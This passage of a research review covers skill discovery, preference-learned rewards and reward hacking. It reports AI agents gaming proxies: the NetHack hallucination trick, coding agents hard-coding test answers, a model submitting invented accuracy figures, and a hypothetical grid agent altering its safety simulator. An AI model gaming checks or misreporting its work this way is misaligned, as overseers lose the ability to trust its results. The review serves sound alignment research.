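The first test used a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas. The agent started in the centre and observed only its own two coordinates. The answers to the comparison questions came from a formula that rewarded distance and penalised hazards, not from a person. LSD skills spread over the whole room, including the hazardous areas, whereas HaSD skills covered the safe parts well and mostly avoided the hazards.

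A penalty on side effects would not have helped here, because the state contains only two coordinates and crossing a hazard has no lasting effect on either. An annotator who watches the path can still object to it, without anyone having to add hazards to the state.

Hussonnois and colleagues then trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing a skill at every step. The controller was rewarded only for reaching them, so the task reward was a proxy that omitted the hazards, much as the ForageWorld proxy omitted plants. They tested 1,000 goals and averaged the results over nine training runs.

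| Skills available to the controller | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Trained for preferences first, then diversified | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Preferences cut the hazard cost by 44 percent and the success rate by only one percentage point, though the agent still entered hazards. The skills in the third row were safer still, but they covered much less of the room, and the controller missed nearly a third of its goals. Preferences can make an agent less capable if they leave it with too few skills.

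The researchers also tested five robots of increasing complexity in SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated robots and safety tasks. In a room with hazards, two of the simpler robots showed the same pattern as before. The other three, which included a four-legged robot and an ant-like one, learned hardly any useful skills from LSD. They had little contact with the hazards because they barely explored. With HaSD, these robots learned mostly from the preference reward because they could learn so little from the diversity reward.

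In a second room, the comparisons favoured moving a box as far as possible. With every robot, HaSD skills pushed the box over more of the room than LSD skills did. This is the paper's best evidence that preferences can increase capability, because the agent learned from them which object mattered. The targets of focused skills give an agent similar information, but the designer has to name the variable, whereas HaSD needed only choices between recordings.

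### Safety criteria shared by people with different aims

HaSD assumes a single set of preferences. In practice, comparisons often come from many people who want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the idea that such people may still agree about safety. Passengers have different destinations, for example, but none of them wants the car to crash. Lin and Brown write the reward of person $u$ as

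$$r(s,a,u) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,u) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where the shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero otherwise. The agent observes neither part, only the comparisons. Its later task comes with a reward that says nothing about safety, and the aim is to carry the shared part over to that task.

An obvious approach is to learn one reward from everyone's comparisons and add it to the task reward. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough $K$, this learned reward ranks every safe path above every unsafe one. But it also reflects people's own goals. Lin and Brown also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all paths exactly as that group would. An agent that adds this reward to a new task's reward is then encouraged to pursue the majority's old task. The designer must also choose how much weight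 to give the learned reward, and a poor choice makes the agent either less safe or worse at the task.

Their alternative is to turn the preferences into skills:

1. A neural network called an encoder reads a batch of 16 comparisons by the same person and assigns the batch a label $z$, which stands for what that person seems to want.
2. The program learns a reward for each label, and then a policy that does well on that reward. These policies are the skills. A variant learns the policies directly from the comparisons.
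3. For a new task, a controller learns to choose a label at each step. It maximises the task reward alone, and the skills no longer change.

Every skill should then be safe, because everyone whose comparisons shaped it wanted safety. The differences between people also provide a useful range of skills to combine. A penalty keeps the controller's choices close to labels common in the preference data, because an unusual label could produce behaviour that nobody approved.

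The tests used six simulated environments. In one, a ball had to reach a target without touching hazardous regions. The simulated annotators preferred paths to the four corners of the map, and in the new tasks the target could be anywhere on it. In another, annotators wanted an ant-like robot to run in one of four directions below a speed limit, and the new tasks covered 40 directions. The table gives averages over all six environments. Rewards are scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained with the true safety reward scores 1. Costs are scaled so that an agent trained on the task reward alone scores 1.

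| Training on the new task | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from preferences, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| True safety reward provided | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The shared criteria therefore still held almost completely on the new tasks. The agent trained on the task reward alone earned far more of that reward, largely by breaking speed limits and leaving the permitted area. The skills prevented the controller from getting most of that extra reward.

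The single learned reward usually did worse than it did under equal weighting. Its cost averaged 0.35 over the ten weights that Lin and Brown tried. The cost rose to 0.45 when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, while the cost of the skills stayed at 0.04 or below.

All the new tasks fell within the range of the annotators' preferences, such as a target between the corners or a speed between two preferred speeds, and the dangers were the same as before. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the skills may not be varied enough for every task. The agents had plenty of safe behaviour to copy, since half of the recorded data came from training on the true safety reward.

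In a small text-based test of the idea, an agent chose between pairs of statements about pets, some of which contained harmful content. An agent trained on the task reward alone chose the harmful statement in 24 percent of cases. An agent trained with the preference-based method never chose it, but its task reward was 0.75 rather than 0.95. A score of 0.75 is about the highest a harmless agent could get, because the harmful statement earned the reward in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

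Lin and Brown also prove that if every skill is optimal for its learned reward, and those rewards rank safe paths above unsafe ones, then no skill takes an unsafe action while a safe path exists. A path built from such skills therefore contains no unsafe actions. If each skill falls short of its best possible return by at most $\delta$, and the controller runs at most $m$ skills, the expected number of violations is at most $m\delta/K$.

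The proof depends on each action being safe or unsafe in itself, so it fails if the danger builds up over several actions. For example, in a two-step task where the total safety cost may not exceed 1, one skill might incur a cost of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, while another does the reverse. Each skill stays within the limit, but a controller that runs the first step of one and the second step of the other incurs a cost of 2. Making skills run for longer before the controller can switch reduces this risk but makes behaviour less flexible.

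### Separate rewards for what is done and how

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards for preferences about which skills an agent uses, and in what order, and preferences about how it carries out each one. The high-level reward $r_H(z^-, s, z)$ can express the first kind because it depends on the previous skill $z^-$, the state $s$ and the next skill $z$. The low-level reward $r_L(s, z, a)$ can express the second because it depends on the state, the current skill and the primitive action $a$. Both are added to existing rewards for completing the task and its parts.

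They prove that this pair can express preferences that an ordinary reward $r(s,a)$ cannot. For example, suppose a kitchen robot must move apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them. When it is standing at the sink after delivering one of each, the right next step depends on which item it delivered last. The state is the same either way, so $r(s,a)$ must treat the two cases alike. A designer could avoid the problem by adding the last delivery to the state, but the two-level form keeps track of the current and previous skills automatically.

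In their experiments, a person describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language and a language model, GPT-4o, writes the rewards as computer code. The program discards code that doesn't run, trains an agent on each remaining reward, and keeps the agents that complete the task. There were three simulated environments:

- In Rescue World, a robot should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying them.
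- In iTHOR, a household simulator, a robot should alternate apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg.
- In Kitchen, an agent should chop vegetables in a given order.

Among the agents that completed the task, these shares fully followed the description:

| Rewards | Rescue World | iTHOR | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, written by GPT-4o | 69% | 62.5% | 93% |
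| Single-level, written by GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Task rewards only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Kitchen result has a different explanation from the other two. A single-level reward can express the chopping order, and an expert-written one produced the right behaviour every time. GPT-4o usually failed to write such a reward because the code had to determine from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. With two levels, the code could refer to the skill "chop onion". Describing behaviour in terms of skills can therefore reduce mistakes in the reward, even when a single-level reward could express the same behaviour.

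Unlike in skill discovery, the designer supplied the list of skills in this work. In Kitchen, the skills' policies were also fixed in advance, so that test concerned only the order of the skills. Qian and colleagues leave jointly discovering skills and designing rewards for them to future work.

### One reward for each described skill

In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) had already used language to train the skills themselves. They worked with NetHack, a long and difficult game in which a character explores a dungeon, and described five skills in a sentence or two each. The Discoverer explores a level, the Descender and the Ascender find the stairs down and up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

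For each description, a language model compared pairs of game situations and chose the one that fitted better. The system used these choices to learn a separate reward for each skill, with the same Bradley–Terry model that HaSD uses. A larger language model then wrote code that determined when each skill could start and stop, and code that chose between the skills during training. Once the agent had learned the skills, a user could describe a new task in words, and the language model would write a short program as the new controller. The agent needed no further training.

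Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with an agent that learned from a single reward for the whole task, derived in the same way from a language model's preferences. MaestroMotif reached the Gnomish Mines, a branch of the dungeon, in 46 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for the single-reward agent. It reached Delphi, a deeper level, in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 2 percent. On a task that included finding the Mines, eating there when hungry and then going on to Delphi, MaestroMotif succeeded in 8 percent of attempts and the single-reward agent never succeeded. The single-reward agent did worse even though it was trained separately for each task.

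Dividing the behaviour into skills clearly made the agent more capable, partly because its designers knew the game and chose skills that suited it. The agent also had to learn the skills together. When it practised only one skill per episode, most of them failed, because some skills depend on others. For example, the agent can practise the Merchant skill only after other skills have brought the character to a shop.

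The researchers also tested agents trained to maximise the game's score. These agents collected many points but rarely reached the places or carried out the transactions in the test tasks. Adding a reward for the task raised success at reaching the Mines to only 3 percent. Score is therefore a poor proxy for what NetHack players value. This result is weaker evidence of reward hacking than the boat race, because an agent can neglect a hard task without exploiting anything.

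### Preferences as another proxy

A reward learned from preferences is also a proxy. It can omit things people care about or reward the wrong thing, and an agent can exploit it while learning a skill, just as it can exploit a task reward. Human feedback would then have moved the gap between proxy and true reward from the task to the skill. The error may also spread further, because the agent reuses its skills on every later task.

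Too little feedback is one source of error. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD skills were no better aligned than LSD skills, which are learned without any. The standard setting for the circular room was ten rounds of 128 comparisons. Hussonnois and colleagues also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, and the results were close to those from simulated answers. But this was an easy case, because they had designed the task and the hazards were obvious.

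The rest of their experiments used the same formula to answer the questions and grade the results. They therefore measure how well the agent recovers a known reward, but can't show whether the answers express what people want. The formula for the circular room adds points for distance and subtracts a point for each step in a hazard, so a long path through a hazard can score higher than a short safe one. Some of the remaining hazard cost may come from behaviour that the simulated annotator preferred.

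Lin and Brown also simulated their annotators, and a similar trade-off affects their proof. The proof that everyone ranks safe paths above unsafe ones requires a penalty $K$ of more than twice the path length times the largest single-step reward. In the ball task, comparisons covered 16 steps and each step at the target earned 1, so $K$ would have to exceed 32. The experiments used 10 because larger penalties hampered exploration. An annotator who adds up rewards would therefore prefer a path with 12 steps at the target and one unsafe step, worth 2 in total, to a safe path that never reaches the target. The skills were still much safer than training on the task reward alone, although the experiments did not meet the proof's condition.

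To test the effect of annotators' mistakes, they reversed some of the answers at random. As they reversed more, safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed, so a designer who monitored only task performance would miss the problem. Safety also got worse when the encoder had fewer comparisons from each person. If a small batch contains only unsafe paths, the person can only pick the less unsafe one, and the program may learn that the person wants it.

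Random mistakes are easier to deal with than shared ones. If every annotator overlooks the same danger, the comparisons contain no sign of it, and collecting more of them will not help. Lin and Brown leave open whether real people's comparisons contain the shared safety criteria that their method needs.

Qian and colleagues had people judge the finished behaviour, which is a more independent check. Thirty participants watched videos without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how well the agents followed the description on a scale from 1 to 5. In Rescue World, agents trained with two-level rewards averaged 4.64 overall, and those trained with single-level rewards averaged 3.46. For the chopping order in Kitchen, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings confirm that the agents trained with two-level rewards followed the description, although nobody tested whether the description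 was missing anything.

The iTHOR results include a clear case of a faulty proxy. GPT-4o's single-level rewards penalised closeness to the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an object, so the robot could approach the stool at other times without penalty. It scored worse on avoidance than a robot with no such penalty, at −35 against −23, where 0 is perfect. The two-level rewards brought the average to −4, though a quarter of those agents still did not fully avoid the stool.

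In MaestroMotif, a language model's preferences stand in for a person's, and the two may differ. An agent trained with an earlier version of the method had triggered NetHack's signal for finding the Oracle, a character in the game, without reaching her. Klissarov and colleagues wrote prohibitions into the skill descriptions. The language model was to reject anything that angered the player character's god, and the Merchant skill was to be "careful not to steal from stores". Their main results measure task completion, so they don't show whether the skills complied with these prohibitions.

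None of these experiments trained skills more and more intensively on a learned reward while people judged whether the behaviour was still what they wanted. Lin and Brown came closest when they varied the length of skill training and found that safety stayed fairly stable. But they trained the skills on recorded behaviour, which left little opportunity to find new ways of exploiting the reward. HaSD's repeated questions may help prevent such exploits, since a person can mark one down once it appears. But in the one test with human answers, the researchers collected all the comparisons and fixed the learned reward before training began, so nobody could correct it afterwards.

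## The view that a more capable agent exploits a flawed reward more

A weak agent often misses both good solutions and flaws in its reward because it never tries the long sequences of actions that lead to them. Anything that helps it find such sequences should help it find both. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, a stronger agent is also more likely to settle on the exploit. On this view, skills that speed up learning will also speed up reward hacking. Side-effect penalties and human feedback can narrow the gap between the proxy and the true reward, but a capable enough agent will find any gap that remains.

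Wang and colleagues call the general form of this argument the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward function reduces everything people care about to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader may not distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training pushes the model towards it, and more intensive training pushes it more strongly. This mechanism is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often it operates and in which agents.

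### Four environments and four kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022. They trained agents in four simulated environments, where the agents controlled cars in traffic, set public health rules during a pandemic, dosed insulin for a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and varied how capable the agents were.

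| What the researchers increased | Environment | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the agent's neural network | all four | usually rose | fell with five of the nine proxies |
| Training time | Riverraid | rose | rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's actions | traffic | about the same | fell |
| Accuracy of the agent's observations | pandemic | about the same | fell slightly |

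With four of the proxies, the true return fell abruptly as the network grew. The clearest example is the traffic proxy that rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks let cars from the ramp merge onto the main road, but agents with networks above a certain size held those cars back. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions. They make it hard to predict a large agent's behaviour from that of smaller ones, which may show no sign of the change. The researchers therefore proposed a test for methods that detect abnormal policies, and offered some simple detectors as a starting point.

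These agents were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers had deliberately introduced the flaws. Even so, the larger networks did no harm with four of the nine proxies. The results support the claim that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more, but not that they always do.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues defend the stronger claim with a mathematical model. A designer has a true reward $r^*$, which gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe while it maintains a company's software. The agent receives a fixed proxy reward $\hat r$, learns how its environment works, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls both rewards "consequentialist" because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent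 brought it about.

The paper defines catastrophe using two hypothetical robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world to suit that function, with terrible results. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these two cases. An agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal can therefore do worse than an untrained one.

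A more realistic example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

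The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the proxy must convey about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. If the designer conveys the proxy through human comparisons, those comparisons must contain at least this many bits. The right side is the product of two factors.

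The second factor, $d_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$. Here $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best reward function that anyone could choose without information. If good outcomes are rare, both are close to zero and this factor is large. It corresponds roughly to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

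The other factor is the attainability $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, the chance that a capable agent trying to produce outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. It matters because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. In the paper's simplest example, outcomes fall at random into $L$ groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which one. The agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in most of the groups. Specifying such a proxy takes about $L$ times as much information as identifying a single safe outcome.

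Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001, and even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million. The second factor is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly as much text as a novel contains, and a designer could easily supply it.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one terabyte-long history in a thousand were safe, ten bits would be enough to pick one out. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or attainable outcomes are extraordinarily hard to predict. Marklund and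 colleagues use examples to argue that this condition holds, but they don't measure it.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions, the strictest being that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about another that differed by a few seconds. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of a cell instead of an outcome.

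They argue that this kind of generalisation helps very little. If the environment is deterministic and every outcome in a cell is equally attainable, then reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one outcome in it, and the bound doesn't fall. They call this an extreme form of a natural assumption, and their conclusion depends heavily on it. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, then at least one is attainable about 63 percent of the time, and the attainability factor drops from a million to less than two. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

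In the gridworlds that Colaço Carr and colleagues used, the rewards of different outcomes are far from independent. In ForageWorld, every outcome with a trampled plant has a true reward of 0, wherever the agent is standing and whatever it has collected. An agent that knew this would know the true reward of a huge number of outcomes.

The proof also assumes that what the agent can attain is unrelated to what the designer wants. Focused skills are meant to relate the two. If a controller can act only through skills that avoid plants, outcomes with trampled plants become harder to attain than outcomes with intact ones, and the theorem no longer applies.

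Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy during learning as one way to avoid the problem, much as HaSD does by repeatedly asking questions.

The other remedy in the paper is to limit the agent. Its last theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that earns proxy reward but is penalised for straying from the best uninformed behaviour. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than that behaviour. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes do better than others in the real environment. The theorem shows that a little capability can be better than none even in this pessimistic model, but it gives no method for finding the right penalty strength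 and no minimum for the gain, which could be tiny.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The NetHack agent that triggered the signal for finding the Oracle is the most striking example of better exploration leading to an exploit. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives agents some of a language model's common sense to help them explore. NetHack often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." As in the later MaestroMotif, the agents learned from a reward based on a language model's comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compared 500,000 pairs of these messages. The researchers trained agents on this reward alone or together with a reward from the game.

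The method made agents more capable. An agent trained on the learned reward alone scored more points than one trained directly on points. Agents trained on both rewards reached dungeon levels that agents trained only on the task reward never reached.

The hardest test was to find the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent earned the task reward only when it found her, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts according to the original paper. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, put the figure at 40 percent. But when the researchers looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it almost never left the first level. Its method was this:

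1. The agent stays alive on the first level for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. It starts to hallucinate, so other monsters appear to it as random creatures from elsewhere in the game.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks.
4. If the agent survives for long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The environment checks only how the nearby character appears, so it records a success.

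An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. The flaw was already there, but exploiting it required the agent to wait, fight and hold back in the right order, and only the agent that explored better managed this. The quality of the guidance also mattered, as the 70-billion-parameter model led agents to the Oracle, real or hallucinated, much more consistently than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition" because the trick appeared only when the agent pursued both rewards together.

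Other results in the same paper are evidence against a simple link between capability and hacking. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. When they tried a version of the task that didn't count hallucinated Oracles, the agent still found her, though less often, so it had been capable of the intended solution all along. For MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the Oracle task with reaching Delphi, where she lives.

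The treatment of pets is another counterexample. A NetHack player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. It also stops the pet from killing monsters that would have earned the player points, but most players would object to doing it. The agent trained on points killed its pet 99 percent of the time. The agent trained on the learned reward got a higher score and killed its pet 33 percent of the time. How much an agent exploits a flawed reward seems to depend as much on the source of its capability as on the amount.

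### Hacking rates in language-model agents

Language models improve quickly and work on many tasks where cheating is possible, so researchers can now measure how hacking changes with capability. Some results show more capable models hacking more, and others show them hacking less.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests for each programming task contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on the original tasks, cheated 54 percent of the time on one set of these impossible tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The most obvious way capability could reduce hacking is by helping a model solve the task honestly, which this benchmark makes impossible.

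*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested models on 154 hard programming problems, most of which a good enough model could solve. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking became less common as the models solved more problems. Across all developers, hacking showed no significant trend over time. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded the expected answers in four of these nine, but in only about 1 of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues warn that hacking may have moved to problems harder than those in their set.

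The tasks in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) are much longer, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap grew with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

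The gap is a rough measure of hacking, because both cheating and poor programming can produce it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly a hack. But an agent that tried honestly and failed to make its features work together would also have a gap. Weaker models would make more of these mistakes, so stronger models may appear to hack less partly because they make fewer mistakes.

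*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) avoided this problem by looking for specific exploits in the records of what agents did. Across thirteen models, the share of runs with these exploits ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model, had the highest rate. In one run, it read the script that would check its work, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but was later trained mainly on examples, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This is good evidence that the kind of training matters, although the two models differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

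Thaman also found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text-based games, where hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models tested. Models with a memory of earlier games tended to hack again once they had started.

Recent models still hack often when a shortcut is easy to take. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, such as test examples that nearly duplicated the training data. Seven agents together took the shortcuts in 57 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 21 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the overall rate by only six percentage points.

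Hacking may depend on how hard a task is for the model, which would explain much of this. A more capable model can solve more tasks without hacking, so it has less need to hack on any fixed set of solvable tasks. On tasks it still can't solve, that need remains, and the model may be better at finding a hack. People also tend to give better models harder tasks, which could keep the overall rate of hacking from falling. The BAITBENCH results are harder to explain this way, since many agents took shortcuts they may not have needed.

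We can expect greater capability to reduce hacking only when the honest solution earns at least as much proxy reward as the exploit. In most programming tasks, an honest solution gets full marks, so a model that can write one gains nothing more from cheating. In CoastRunners, however, the boat scored more by going round in circles than it could by finishing the race, so getting better at racing would not have made the agent stop circling.

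### Reach and coarseness

Skills can help an agent reach more distant states, because one choice can carry it through a long sequence of actions. If the agent acts only through skills, its control is also coarser, because it can't adjust the actions between choices.

An episode in ForageWorld lasts up to 60 steps, with four moves available at each step, so there are $4^{60}$ possible sequences of moves, or about $10^{36}$. A controller that runs three skills of 20 steps each, chosen from a set of 16, has only $16^3 = 4{,}096$ plans, so it can try them all. It will probably find any exploit that one of those plans performs, even one that takes 60 well-chosen moves, but it can't find any other exploit, however long it trains.

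The evidence on reach mostly supports the pessimistic view. Better exploration led Motif's NetHack agent to the hallucination trick, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that stronger search may uncover exploits that earlier methods missed. This support is indirect because the Motif agent explored better due to its reward and had no skills in the sense used here. A direct test would give the same agent different sets of skills and count the exploits it found with each.

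Greater capability can also make an exploit less attractive. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent from OpenAI that learned from videos of human players and then trained for rewards such as obtaining a crafting table. A glitch let it make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted this as success, but the item was useless, so the agent never made the tools it needed for later rewards. A second version learned from videos of the first few minutes of play, in which people repeatedly make basic tools, and it didn't fall back on the glitch. It could already craft real items, which led to much larger rewards later. These skills protected the agent because the intended behavior eventually earned more reward than the exploit, which was not true in the boat race.

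The evidence on coarseness is more favourable to skills. In the closest experiment, a traffic test, Pan and colleagues varied the precision of the agent's actions by rounding each one to the nearest multiple of some step size. Agents with coarse steps earned about as much proxy reward as agents with fine steps, and more true reward. Nobody had chosen the coarse actions for safety, so fine control itself seems to have helped agents exploit the proxy. The skills that Lin and Brown trained on people's preferences also restricted the controller, and kept it from earning extra reward by breaking speed limits.

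Agents with ordinary and DUSDi skills still did damage in the gridworlds, which suggests that coarse choices alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking. Protection depends on which behaviours the skills leave out, and a small set of skills can leave out safe behaviours as easily as harmful ones.

Skills can also extend an agent's reach without making its control coarser. Many agents keep their single actions alongside their skills, as Sutton and colleagues' planner did when its goal was in the middle of a room. These agents can still adjust every step, so they should be the most worrying to anyone who expects capability to worsen reward hacking.

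## How much discovered skills improve an agent

Researchers working on harder games have compared agents that have skills with agents that don't, which Colaço Carr and colleagues did not do. Skills helped where rewards were rare and hard to reach, but the results elsewhere are much less clear.

### Fewer decisions

A corridor 20 steps long shows why skills might help. The agent starts at the closed end and earns a reward when it reaches the other. If it steps back and forth at random, it needs 400 steps on average, because the time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance. If it instead has two skills, one that moves it five steps forward and one that moves it five steps back, the corridor is only four choices long. An agent choosing between these skills at random reaches the reward after 16 choices on average, or 80 steps.

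Skills can also help an agent work out which of its choices earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. With the simplest learning methods, information about the reward moves back one choice per trip, much as it did per sweep of the four-room map. This information takes 20 successful trips to reach the start of the corridor when the agent chooses single steps, and four when it chooses skills. Skills may also transfer, so an agent that has learned to walk down one corridor may not have to learn it again for the next.

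In real games, skills can reduce the number of decisions even more. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reports that reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions with single actions and a handful with skills. In Private Eye, a detective game, an agent needs about 600 correct decisions in sequence to find a gun. A single skill learned the whole route, but the researchers had stopped that skill from ending. In normal play, the agent's skills last five steps on average, so it would have to choose this one about 120 times.

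### Skills discovered in Atari games

Wayfarer, the agent in that work, discovers its skills without a task reward or a list of state variables. It learns to summarise each screen in a few numbers that change as slowly as possible during play. A slowly changing number tends to track something large, such as which region of the map the agent is in. Wayfarer uses five of these numbers and learns two skills for each, one to raise it and one to lower it. It also trains the summary to predict the agent's actions, which makes the numbers less likely to track things the agent can't control, such as a timer. At each decision, Wayfarer chooses among these ten skills and the game's 18 single actions.

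The tests used ten Atari games on which progress had been slow. Rainbow and IQN, two of the agents in the comparison, learn directly from play, as Wayfarer does, but have no skills. DreamerV3 has no skills either, but it learns a model of the game and practises inside it. These are median scores for five of the games:

| Game | Wayfarer | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
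| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,108 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 40,468 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,625 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Solaris | 1,870 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 12,327 |
| Beam Rider | 5,168 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 16,927 |

Across all ten games, Wayfarer beat Rainbow and IQN and roughly matched DreamerV3. Learning skills is therefore one way to make progress on these games, but learning a good model of the game can work about as well.

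Wayfarer differs from other agents in more than its skills, so a better test of the skills is to remove them and keep everything else the same. With skills, the median score relative to humans was 2.5 times as high, but the mean was only 1.2 times as high. Another version used skills only to explore and never learned how valuable each one was. It remained competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Part of that shortfall came from its cruder way of exploring. When both versions explored in the same way, learning the value of skills helped only slightly. The evidence that skills improve exploration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve credit assignment.

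The evidence for transfer is two skills that the researchers picked out. Wayfarer learned both when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In other rooms, the skills still had the agent climb down ladders, follow ropes and avoid deadly skulls. The paper calls its evidence for these separate benefits anecdotal.

Wayfarer tends to use skills in rooms it has just found and shifts to single actions as a room becomes familiar. The skills help it collect useful experience, from which it learns a finer policy that no longer depends on them.

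### Exploration or long-term reasoning in NetHack

NetHack is a good test of whether skills help over long periods, since a successful game takes tens of thousands of turns. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on it for 30 billion steps with a method called SOL. They rewarded one skill for points and another for health, and trained both together with a controller that chose between them. SOL scored higher than an agent without skills, even when that agent also received the health reward. The hierarchy helped only when its skills had useful rewards of their own. When the controller and skills all learned from the task reward alone, the agent did no better than one without skills.

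The two skills in that test came from the designers. In two small games built from NetHack's parts, Henaff and colleagues replaced most of the hand-written rewards with rewards from DIAYN, which are higher when a skill is easier to recognise. The agent learned more slowly than with the hand-written rewards but ended up about as good, and clearly better than an agent without skills. One of its skills still learned from the task reward.

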